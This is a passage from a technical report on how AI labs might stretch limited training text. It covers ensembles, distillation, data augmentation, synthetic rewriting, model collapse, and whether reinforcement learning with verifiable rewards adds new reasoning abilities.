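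Even a single model could be used as a "teacher" to train a better model of the same size. This process, self-distillation, brought a 300-million-parameter model's loss down to about 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model trained on the original text alone. The teacher has no information that was not in the text, but one theory is that the new model combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, which makes it a kind of ensemble of two. The training data had to include the original text as well as the teacher's output, because models trained only on other models' output can deteriorate.

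### Do the gains show up in tests?

Kim and colleagues tested their models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense, and SciQ and ARC Easy, which cover school-level science. Their best ensemble beat their best model without strong regularisation by 9% on average, and the best distilled model beat the ordinary model of its size by about 7%. They chose their methods by loss alone and ran these tests only at the end, so they could not have tuned the methods to the questions. The results show that the lower loss was of some use, but the questions cover common knowledge that is plentiful in web text, so they don't measure how the models would handle unfamiliar kinds of task.

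The most striking result was in mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. They compared it with the same model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens, using the settings of the researchers who designed that training.

| Training | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.3% |
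| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repetition | 35.8% |
| 4 billion tokens, ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble of eight models, trained on 4 billion tokens, beat the single model trained on all 73 billion, which Kim and colleagues report as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But better settings and repeated data accounted for about half of the improvement on 4 billion tokens, and the 73-billion-token model was trained without them. With the same tuning, it might have scored higher, which would make the gain smaller. The ensemble also had 24 billion parameters in total, against 3 billion for the single model. Strong weight decay, which was crucial to the earlier results, did not help here.

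### The Slowrun competition

In February 2026 the research company Q Labs turned this kind of work into an open competition, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest held-out loss wins. One track has almost no limit on computing power. Its first entry, a single model of 2.7 billion parameters trained with heavy weight decay, had a loss of 3.402, and Q Labs initially put its multiplier at 2.4. A day later, averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264. By 19 March, Q Labs reported a multiplier of 10 from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total.

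In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the figure to 12.9. An ordinary ensemble is wasteful because every member starts from scratch. The q0 method instead collects many models from a few long training runs:

1. Every two epochs, the training program saves a copy of the model. It then raises the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, so that the parameters move away from where they had settled, and lowers it again before saving the next copy.
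2. After the first few copies, each new one learns from its predecessor as well as from the text. The predecessor gives a probability for every possible next token, which shows which wrong answers were plausible. The text gives only the right answer.
3. At the end, the program weights the copies according to how well they predict a small set of unseen text together. Some copies that are poor individually get a large weight because they are right where the others are wrong.

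The largest version used five runs of 192 epochs each, or 960 in total, and saved 480 copies.

These multipliers are much higher than Kim and colleagues' partly because the baseline is weaker. Kim and colleagues' baseline already used repetition and a well-chosen model size, while Slowrun's is Nanochat, a simple public training program that goes through its data once. The table places several results from *q0* on the Nanochat reference curve. The multipliers for one and four ordinary epochs come from applying the same interpolation to the published losses.

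| Training on 100 million tokens | Held-out loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nanochat, one epoch | 4.732 | 1 |
| Slowrun model, one ordinary epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| Slowrun model, four ordinary epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Ensemble of eight, 256 epochs in total | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs in total | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 epochs in total | 2.987 | 12.9 |

A larger and better-designed model accounts for a factor of 2.3 before any text is repeated, and four ordinary epochs bring the total to 4. The rest of the method contributes a further factor of about 3. On this curve, the competition's opening entry would score 3.9 instead of 2.4, so a multiplier depends heavily on the baseline used.

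Mandal and colleagues used the same three question sets as Kim and colleagues. The ordinary ensemble averaged 64.4% and the largest q0 version 66.0%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. On the reference curve for test scores, that gain raises the multiplier from 12.2 to 16. The curve is so flat in this range that small differences in score change the multiplier a lot, and each individual score has a standard error of about one point. The improvement in loss is more reliable, since repeated runs gave nearly the same value.

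### Smaller batches and altered text

Other studies from 2026 reduce overfitting by making each epoch a little different from the last. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) looked at batch size, the amount of text the program processes between adjustments to the parameters. Labs usually prefer large batches, which let many chips work at once. Small batches give a noisier estimate of the right adjustment, and the noise seems to make memorising harder.

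Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one billion tokens. Cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Joining documents in new combinations each epoch and changing how the network stores its vocabulary lowered the loss further, to 2.946 at 32 epochs. At the smaller batch size, extra weight decay made little difference. Some of these techniques therefore have overlapping effects, and multiplying their separate gains would overstate the total.

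In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the text itself. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens. On unaltered text, its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, and presenting half of the passages backwards lowered it to 3.910. The best combination reached 3.805 by using a lower rate of random replacement, some reversed passages, and some exercises in predicting a token further ahead.

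Some changes were much less useful. Training the model to predict each of the next five tokens equally often gave no improvement, apparently because too little of the training then went to predicting the next one. The baseline used a weight decay of 0.033, far below the 0.8 that Kim and colleagues found best for a model of the same size, so part of the benefit might disappear with stronger weight decay.

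### Do diffusion language models use repeated text better?

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns to predict missing tokens after the training program hides a random share of a passage, sometimes a few tokens and sometimes nearly all. To write new text, it starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several steps.

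Diffusion training seems well suited to repetition, because different tokens are missing each time the model is trained on a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that autoregressive models were better at first, but began to overfit after more epochs. The diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them in loss and on other tests.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion models' advantage to ordinary regularisation, which comes from randomly hiding tokens. It reports that autoregressive models do as well or better when they are also suitably regularised.

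Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training both diffusion and autoregressive models with strong weight decay. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60 and its autoregressive counterpart 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion losses are only upper bounds, so the small remaining difference doesn't show that the autoregressive model was better. But diffusion's large advantage disappeared, as it did at two other model sizes. Its advantage in the earlier comparison seems to have come mainly from poor regularisation of the autoregressive models.

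Hiding tokens can still be useful. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on partly hidden text as well as normal text. When added to strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much data. Their most striking test result, a 10-percentage-point gain on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, means little because the model's score rose from 45% to 55% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

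### How much computation do these methods need?

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token extends easily to ensembles:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens seen × ensemble members

Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb implies 16 epochs for each member of their ensemble of five, so each saw 3.2 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training all five took 6 × 1.4 billion × 3.2 billion × 5, or about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. A single pass by a model of the size Chinchilla's rule recommends would take 1.2 × 10^16. The ensemble therefore used about 11,000 times as much computation. Larger models account for a factor of 140, repetition for 16 and the number of members for 5.

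For the largest q0 version, the 960 epochs already include all five runs, so the formula gives 6 × 1.8 billion × 96 billion, or 1.0 × 10^21 operations. The actual total is roughly three times that, because the network passes the text through ten of its 30 layers five times and training each copy also requires running its predecessor. If 12.9 times as much fresh text were available, training a model of the same size on it once would take 1.4 × 10^19 operations. Even without the tripling, q0 uses about 75 times as many.

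Time can be a tighter limit than the number of chips. Small batches must be processed one after another, so adding chips shortens training only up to a point. Min extrapolated the best recipe to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens. Training would take about 214 epochs, or 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. Min presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it suggests that a lab with a deadline would have to accept larger batches and a smaller gain.

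### Would the gains survive at frontier scale?

Plain repetition has been tested on the most text. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens, about 750 times fewer than the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for its largest model. The studies that train models from scratch with stronger regularisation and ensembles stop at about 3 billion tokens, 11,000 times fewer than DeepSeek used. Slowrun and q0 use 330,000 times fewer, and Q Labs says it is an open question how the winning methods would behave at larger scales.

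There are some grounds for optimism. The advantage Kim and colleagues found held as their data grew eightfold, and separate teams have found benefits from ensembles and strong regularisation. But predictions far beyond the data depend heavily on the choice of equation. Xu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla equation fits this kind of training badly, because extra data helps larger models more. Their own equation fits Kim and colleagues' results much better. Yet when fitted to their own experiments and extended to 33 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of about 0.9 for a very large, strongly regularised model, while Kim and colleagues' curve gives about 2.0. The two setups differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap.

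I expect regularisation in particular to help frontier labs less than it helped Kim and colleagues, because the labs' models overfit less.

The largest model in that study had seven parameters for every distinct token, whereas DeepSeek's model has about 20 tokens for every parameter. A model that sees most of its text only once or twice has little chance to memorise it. Strong regularisation would matter more if labs made their models much larger relative to their data, but that is expensive. At seven parameters per token, 33 trillion tokens would require a model with 231 trillion parameters. Training five such models for 16 epochs would take about 3.7 × 10^30 operations, roughly 7,000 times the total for Grok 4.

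A version that needs less computation is feasible. An ensemble of five models the size of DeepSeek's, each trained for 16 epochs, would need about 8 × 10^26 operations, less than twice the total used to train Grok 4. Nobody has published the multiplier that such an ensemble would achieve.

Labs may not need anything so elaborate for some years. The very sparse model imagined for 2028 would need 4.5 times as much text as is available, and by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, five ordinary epochs on the same text are worth as much as one epoch on 4.5 times as much distinct text. The main doubt is whether the formula holds for such models, because it comes from experiments on dense networks, and a sparse mixture-of-experts model has many more parameters in which to memorise what it has already seen.

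## Can machine-written text replace missing human text?

Machine-written text can replace some of the missing human text, but the largest reported gains overstate how much. In most experiments, the model that writes the text has learned from far more data than the model that trains on it, so part of the gain comes from that extra data. One team trained its generator only on the corpus it was meant to extend. The generated text raised test scores about half as much as a much larger corpus would have. It improved prediction less in the larger runs, and it could not supply knowledge that the corpus lacked.

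### Rewriting documents

The simplest kind of synthetic data for pre-training is a rephrased document. A language model restates the facts from a web page in new sentences, which are then used to train a model, often called the student.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tried this on 200 million tokens of web text, the same amount as in their work on ensembles. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to rewrite each of 164,000 documents as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times, which produced about 3.7 billion tokens. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. Its loss on real web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, a data-efficiency multiplier of 1.48. This gain came on top of repetition and well-tuned weight decay, which the baseline already used. The gain had almost levelled off by 32 rewrites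 per document.

Keeping related texts together worked better. The multiplier rose to 1.64 when the team joined all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end. It reached 1.80 when the team instead inserted short explanations, written by Llama, into the original to show how each part follows from the part before. With these long documents, students could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. The gains also add to those from ensembles, whereas the gains from self-distillation do not.

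A model can also write very different texts about the same facts, such as questions with answers, comparisons or worked explanations. This suits a small specialist corpus, where each fact may appear only once. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) combined this method with rephrasing. They used reinforcement learning to train a small existing model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, as the generator, rewarding it for good prose, faithfulness to the source, and coverage of material that the student model had not yet learned. Whenever the student stopped improving, they retrained the generator and added a new batch of text.

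The student models had between 400 million and 2 billion parameters, and a tenth of the text the Chinchilla rule recommends. Adding machine-written text made the corpus worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repeating it did. The two larger students scored slightly higher than models trained on the same total amount of distinct human text.

These multipliers are not comparable with Kim and colleagues', because they come from average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests. The largest student scored 58.6%, against 54.5% with repetition and 57.8% with distinct human text. At every size, the student scored higher than the model trained on human text on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but lower on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the right continuation of a passage. Yu and Xiong used FLAN, a collection of instructions and questions, as their reference for judging which texts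 would be useful. This probably pushed the generator towards text that resembles test questions.

Faithfulness to the source mattered a great deal. Before its extra training, the generator produced a relevant question with a correct answer 35% of the time, compared with 96% afterwards. Without the reward for faithfulness, the multiplier for the smallest student fell from 5.2 to 2.1.

### Does the student borrow the generator's data?

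Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the 200 million that Kim and colleagues' student models had. Llama's rewrites can therefore contain facts, vocabulary and reasoning that appear nowhere in those 200 million tokens. The multiplier of 1.80 measures the combined value of that smaller corpus and access to Llama.

Training on text from a stronger model is a sensible way for a company whose models trail its rivals' to get more data, but a lab that already has the strongest model can't do this. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that such text can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that the performance of the model trained on it soon converges to that of the model that wrote it.

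Kim and colleagues give some reasons to think that rewriting is useful in itself. When they made the student five times larger, it gained more from Llama's text, even though a student closer to Llama's ability should have less to borrow from it. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. Several other teams found that making the rephraser larger stops helping beyond a certain size, which suggests that rephrasing is a fairly simple skill.

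But even a simple skill takes data to learn. Llama could rephrase well because it had been trained on trillions of tokens, and Kim and colleagues used it because training a capable generator from scratch would have cost too much. This objection is weaker for a frontier lab, whose own corpus is large enough to train a model that writes well.

### Learning to write related documents

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by training the generator on the same corpus as the student. Their method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, uses connections between documents that ordinary pre-training ignores. It has four steps:

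1. Software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then pairs documents whose lists are similar. One pair might be a research paper and the code that implements it.
2. A model that has already trained on the corpus learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first. A document can have several partners, which encourages varied output.
3. This generator receives documents drawn at random from the corpus and writes a new, related document for each.
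4. A new model trains on the real and generated documents together. It may see real documents many times, but each generated document only once.

The generated documents often differ more from the original than a paraphrase would. When given a forum post asking for good coffee houses in San Diego, the generator wrote an essay about espresso machines and coffee beans. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator must infer the idea behind a document before it can write another on the same subject, and that the student learns from this extra work.

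In the smaller test, the team had 10 billion tokens of real text and generated 75 billion more. The student trained on 200 billion tokens in total, including about 12 passes over the real text. The team compared it with a model that trained on the same real text 20 times and with one that trained on 200 billion distinct tokens of human text. The larger tests used 50 billion real tokens and a training total of one trillion. The team had only 482 billion distinct tokens for the model with extra human text, so it went through most of them twice. That was about ten times as much real text as the student had, compared with 20 times in the smaller test.

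| Model and real text | Average score, repetition | With generated text | With much more human text | Share of score gain recovered | Share of perplexity gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 42% | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 49% | 17% |
| 6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% | 58% | 29% |

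The 58%, the kind of figure most often quoted for this method, rests on a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Nearly half of that difference comes from one of the six tests, WebQuestions, where the score rose by 3.8 points. Scores on this test are erratic, and two other models that the team treated as equivalent differed on it by more than 5 points. The last column, which uses perplexity on web text, suggests that the method recovered much less of the missing data's value in the larger runs.

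Training a larger model may take less computation than generating text. In the smaller test, a model with twice as many parameters gained 2.7 points from repetition alone, compared with 2.3 for the original model with generated text. Doubling the model's size roughly doubles the computation needed to train it. However, the team matched only the number of tokens that each student saw, and did not count the computation needed to train the generator and write the documents.

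An automatic check found factual errors in 15.1% of generated documents in the smallest test, 8.7% in the middle one and 6.5% in the largest, compared with 1.8% of human-written documents. The generator became more accurate with more data and more parameters, which favours labs that have plenty of both.

### Can a model add information that its corpus lacks?

A common objection to all this is that a model trained on a corpus cannot put anything into its output that was not in the corpus already. The mathematical version is the data processing inequality. Let X be the facts about the world that lie behind the text, D the corpus, and Z anything that a program computes from D alone, such as synthetic documents. Mutual information, written I(X;D), measures how much D reveals about X. The inequality is

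I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

The proof is short. The information that D and Z together give about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The bar means "given that we already know". Anyone who knows D learns nothing more about X from Z, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;D). *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness in the generator does not raise this limit, because random choices are unrelated to the facts.

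The inequality holds only for a closed system, meaning one that receives no outside information. Text from a stronger outside model adds information, as does having a person remove false documents or an automatic checker filter a model's attempts. Yang and colleagues' method is close to a closed system, but it still helped.

Synthetic text could help because the inequality limits what the text contains, and a student never learns everything in its corpus. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory is misleading here because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. For example, the product of two large prime numbers fully determines both primes, so telling the primes to somebody who has the product adds no information in the classical sense, though in practice it might save them years of computation.

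In chess, the rules and a short learning algorithm are enough to determine everything AlphaZero learned, but a student who has only the rules would still benefit from AlphaZero's games. Machine-written text can similarly help a model learn from a corpus by connecting two documents, spelling out an implication or stating a fact in a form that is easier to learn.

Finzi and colleagues use the term "epiplexity" for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They demonstrated it with cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of cells, using a rule that sets each cell's next state based only on its own state and its neighbours'. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. One rule produced a pattern so simple that the model learned it almost at once. Another produced output that looked random, and the model learned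 nothing useful. Under a third, the loss fell slowly as the model learned recurring shapes and how they moved.

All three programs are equally short and use the same amount of computation, but only the third produced much that was worth learning. So computation can make existing information more useful, though it often doesn't, and it can't reveal a fact that the corpus gives no grounds to infer. Synthetic text made this way helps when there is too little text, and sometimes when the text is poor, but it does little to fill gaps in what the corpus covers.

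### Training on abstract patterns first

If simple programs can produce learnable structure, a model might benefit from training on that structure before any text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, using sequences of 12-by-12 grids in which each cell had one of ten states. A small neural network with random parameters set the rule for updating the cells. Each sequence used a different network, so the model had to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. The team used a file-compression program to filter out sequences that were too simple.

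After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models moved on to ordinary pre-training on web text, mathematics or code. Models with 1.6 or 3 billion parameters finished with perplexity 4% to 6% lower than models that started with text, which needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as much training to reach the same perplexity. A 6% drop in perplexity is a drop of about 0.06 in loss. Starting with automata even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts allowed, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, but the gain on a broader set of reasoning tasks was larger.

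Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that much of this advantage depends on how the models are set up. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, using a model with 400 million parameters and 9 billion tokens of text, and found that the automata improved perplexity by 5.4%. Then they shrank the random numbers that the network initially uses to represent tokens. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, more than the automata had, and the two kinds of model became indistinguishable.

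They also tested whether training on abstract patterns is worth the computation. With 100 million tokens of text and a fixed budget of 10^18 operations, using 1%, 5% or 10% of the budget on patterns gave a higher loss than using all of it on repeated text. The patterns also didn't help a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. When the computation for patterns was added to the budget instead of taken from it, the patterns helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those with one billion.

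One possible reason is that models forget the patterns. Stern and colleagues found that models started getting worse at predicting the patterns as soon as training on text began. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve text prediction.

Stern and colleagues' largest model was less than a third of the size of Lee and colleagues' largest. They also did not repeat the test on educational web text, where Lee and colleagues' improvement in perplexity had grown from 4% with 1.6 billion parameters to 6% with 3 billion. But on another collection of web text, Lee and colleagues' improvement had shrunk from 8.6% with 400 million parameters to 5.8% with 3 billion. Stern and colleagues' results at three budgets also showed no sign that the patterns become more useful with scale. For a frontier lab with trillions of tokens of text, these patterns look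 like the least promising kind of synthetic data.

### When does machine-written text make models worse?

Model collapse is the gradual deterioration of models that train on the output of earlier models, starting with the loss of rare material. Suppose one document in a million mentions an obscure fact, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes a million new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how each generation loses a little more of the rare material, until the output is repetitive and predictable.

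Whether training on synthetic data leads to collapse depends mainly on whether it replaces real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple bell-curve model that complete replacement leads to collapse however large the samples are, although larger samples delay it. Keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a result that errors can stay bounded if real data is kept while synthetic data accumulates.

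Other theoretical work sounds much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as significantly greater error than the same amount of natural data would give. By that standard, Yang and colleagues' smaller test could count as collapse, because the student did clearly worse than the model with 200 billion distinct human tokens. But the student did better than a model trained on repeated text, and a lab that has run out of human text can't train on more of it instead.

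The successful experiments also avoid the conditions that cause the worst damage, because they keep the original text, run for only a few rounds and base each new document on a real one. Kim and colleagues got their best results when 75% to 90% of the training sequences came from the mostly synthetic part of their data, and the loss on real text still fell. In Yu and Xiong's smallest test, the method recovered 79% of the benefit that the missing data would have given, but 57% when it discarded each earlier batch of synthetic text. Even their carefully trained generator wrote slightly more predictable text than people do, so repeating the process for many generations could still be harmful.

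Labs have less control over synthetic text that reaches them by accident. More and more web pages contain machine-written passages, often unlabelled, and a lab that collects new pages can't reliably filter those passages out. This makes its older collections of human text more valuable for keeping its training data close to human writing.

### What happens in large training runs?

Developers of large models already use synthetic text in pre-training. Kim and colleagues cite the open models Olmo 3 and Kimi K2, both from 2025, among the releases that use it to improve quality or extend limited data. These releases are good evidence that developers find synthetic text useful, but they don't show how much human text it replaced.

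DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, has published lessons from producing synthetic text on this scale. Having a model extend web documents worked little better than repeating them. Rephrasing documents as summaries nearly matched a much more expensive method, and the company's more elaborate recipe beat both. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the last result, but the first suggests that the easiest way to produce synthetic text in bulk has little advantage over repeating existing text.

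Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the model writing the text is the same size as the model being trained, and each generated token is used once, generating the text adds about a third to the compute needed for training. Paying people to write the text instead would cost thousands of dollars per million tokens.

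It is harder to tell how much generated text would help a lab with no stronger model to copy. Yang and colleagues' trillion-token runs are the closest test, but they used only 50 billion distinct human tokens, 660 times fewer than DeepSeek used for its largest model. The best ratio of generated to real tokens also varied. For the model with 3 billion parameters, it fell from 7.5 in the smaller test to 2.5 in the larger one, then rose to 5 when the team doubled the model's size. Larger models may therefore be able to use more generated text. For a shortage of the size expected around 2028, though, repeating the human text a few more times might be enough, and synthetic text would have to add something that repetition could not.

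## Does reinforcement learning get round the shortage, and do its gains carry over to other tasks?

In subjects where a program can check answers, reinforcement learning gets round the shortage of text because a model can produce its own training examples. But it needs varied problems that the model solves some of the time, and these can also run short. The gains carry over to related tasks, such as from programming to mathematics, but there is little evidence that they carry over to very different ones.

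### Turning computing power into training data

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding its own attempts instead of giving it examples to copy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which labs use to train models to reason, an automatic checker decides the reward. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The training program gives the model a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer.
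2. The model writes several attempts, often eight. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The checker gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

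One experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. A single pass through the problems therefore produces 16,000 attempts, or up to 131 million tokens of worked solutions that nobody had to write. More computing power allows more attempts, so in this sense RLVR uses computation to produce data.

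The checker also adds a little information from outside the model, but very little. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so 16,000 attempts add at most 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes. Everything else in the solutions comes from the model, so RLVR depends heavily on what the model learned in pre-training.

The resulting data can still be better than anything people would have written. Forethought points out that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so experts can build training tasks that lead models to better solutions than their own. This approach doesn't help with skills that no program can check reliably, such as judging which research question is worth pursuing.

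### Why the model must sometimes succeed already

A common version of RLVR, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula:

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/(σ + ε)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score A_i sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

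The table shows how quickly the useful groups disappear as problems get harder, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57.0% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 92.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% |

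At a success rate of 0.01%, the model needs an average of 10,000 attempts to succeed once, which could take 82 million tokens at the token limit Yue and colleagues used. Training on problems of medium difficulty wastes the least effort. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that these problems gave the best average results in all three model settings when the number of attempts was equal.

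Problems also stop being useful once the model has mastered them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, 20 times over. The share of problems it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose further, from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%. This resembles the overfitting that repeated text causes in pre-training. A lab can generate as many attempts as its computing budget allows, but it still needs new problems of the right difficulty.

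### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Since the checker provides so little information, RLVR might only be making the model better at using what it already knows. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k indicates which problems it can solve at all, even if only rarely.

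Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In the experiment with 2,000 problems, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

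Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's working on the hardest problems it had solved from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They could reach a clear verdict on six of these problems, and found a sound solution to five. They concluded that RLVR makes solutions the model can already produce more likely, but loses some of the rare ones. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve.

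Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for the fall in pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model may stop finding rare solutions to other problems. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the gain didn't show in the overall score.

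They then trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model would learn nothing from these under GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group. This version instead gave each failure a reward of −1, which made the wrong answers less probable. Pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult tests. A success rate near zero therefore doesn't always prevent learning, although making wrong answers less probable helps only if the model already gives better ones some probability.

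The team's final method, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 changed by 0.4 percentage points or less. The method is better at preventing losses than at adding new abilities.

RLVR can achieve more when a stronger model first supplies a few worked solutions. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average across five models. They then tried three rounds of training in which a teacher model first wrote solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the student could solve, and RLVR followed on a wider set of problems. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average. The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the new ideas could have come from the teacher. A lab with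 no stronger model to act as teacher could pay experts to write a few dozen solutions. Cai and colleagues also cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve, as the 2025 project ProRL claimed.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, so the problem would count as unsolvable in many tests. If training raises the success rate to 50%, researchers could disagree about whether the model has gained a new ability or already had it, but the model is much more useful either way.

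*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds complex abilities by improving simpler ones the model already has. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time will complete the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

Studies of what changes inside the models also disagree. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training mostly strengthens reasoning patterns established early on, which it interprets as evidence that RLVR brings out existing abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. A new internal feature is weaker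 evidence of a new ability than a newly solvable problem is, because the model may already have been able to do the same thing in another way.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. It describes a middle position, that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and may add abilities near the edge of its competence. Consistent with this, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the original model already gives enough probability to good answers.

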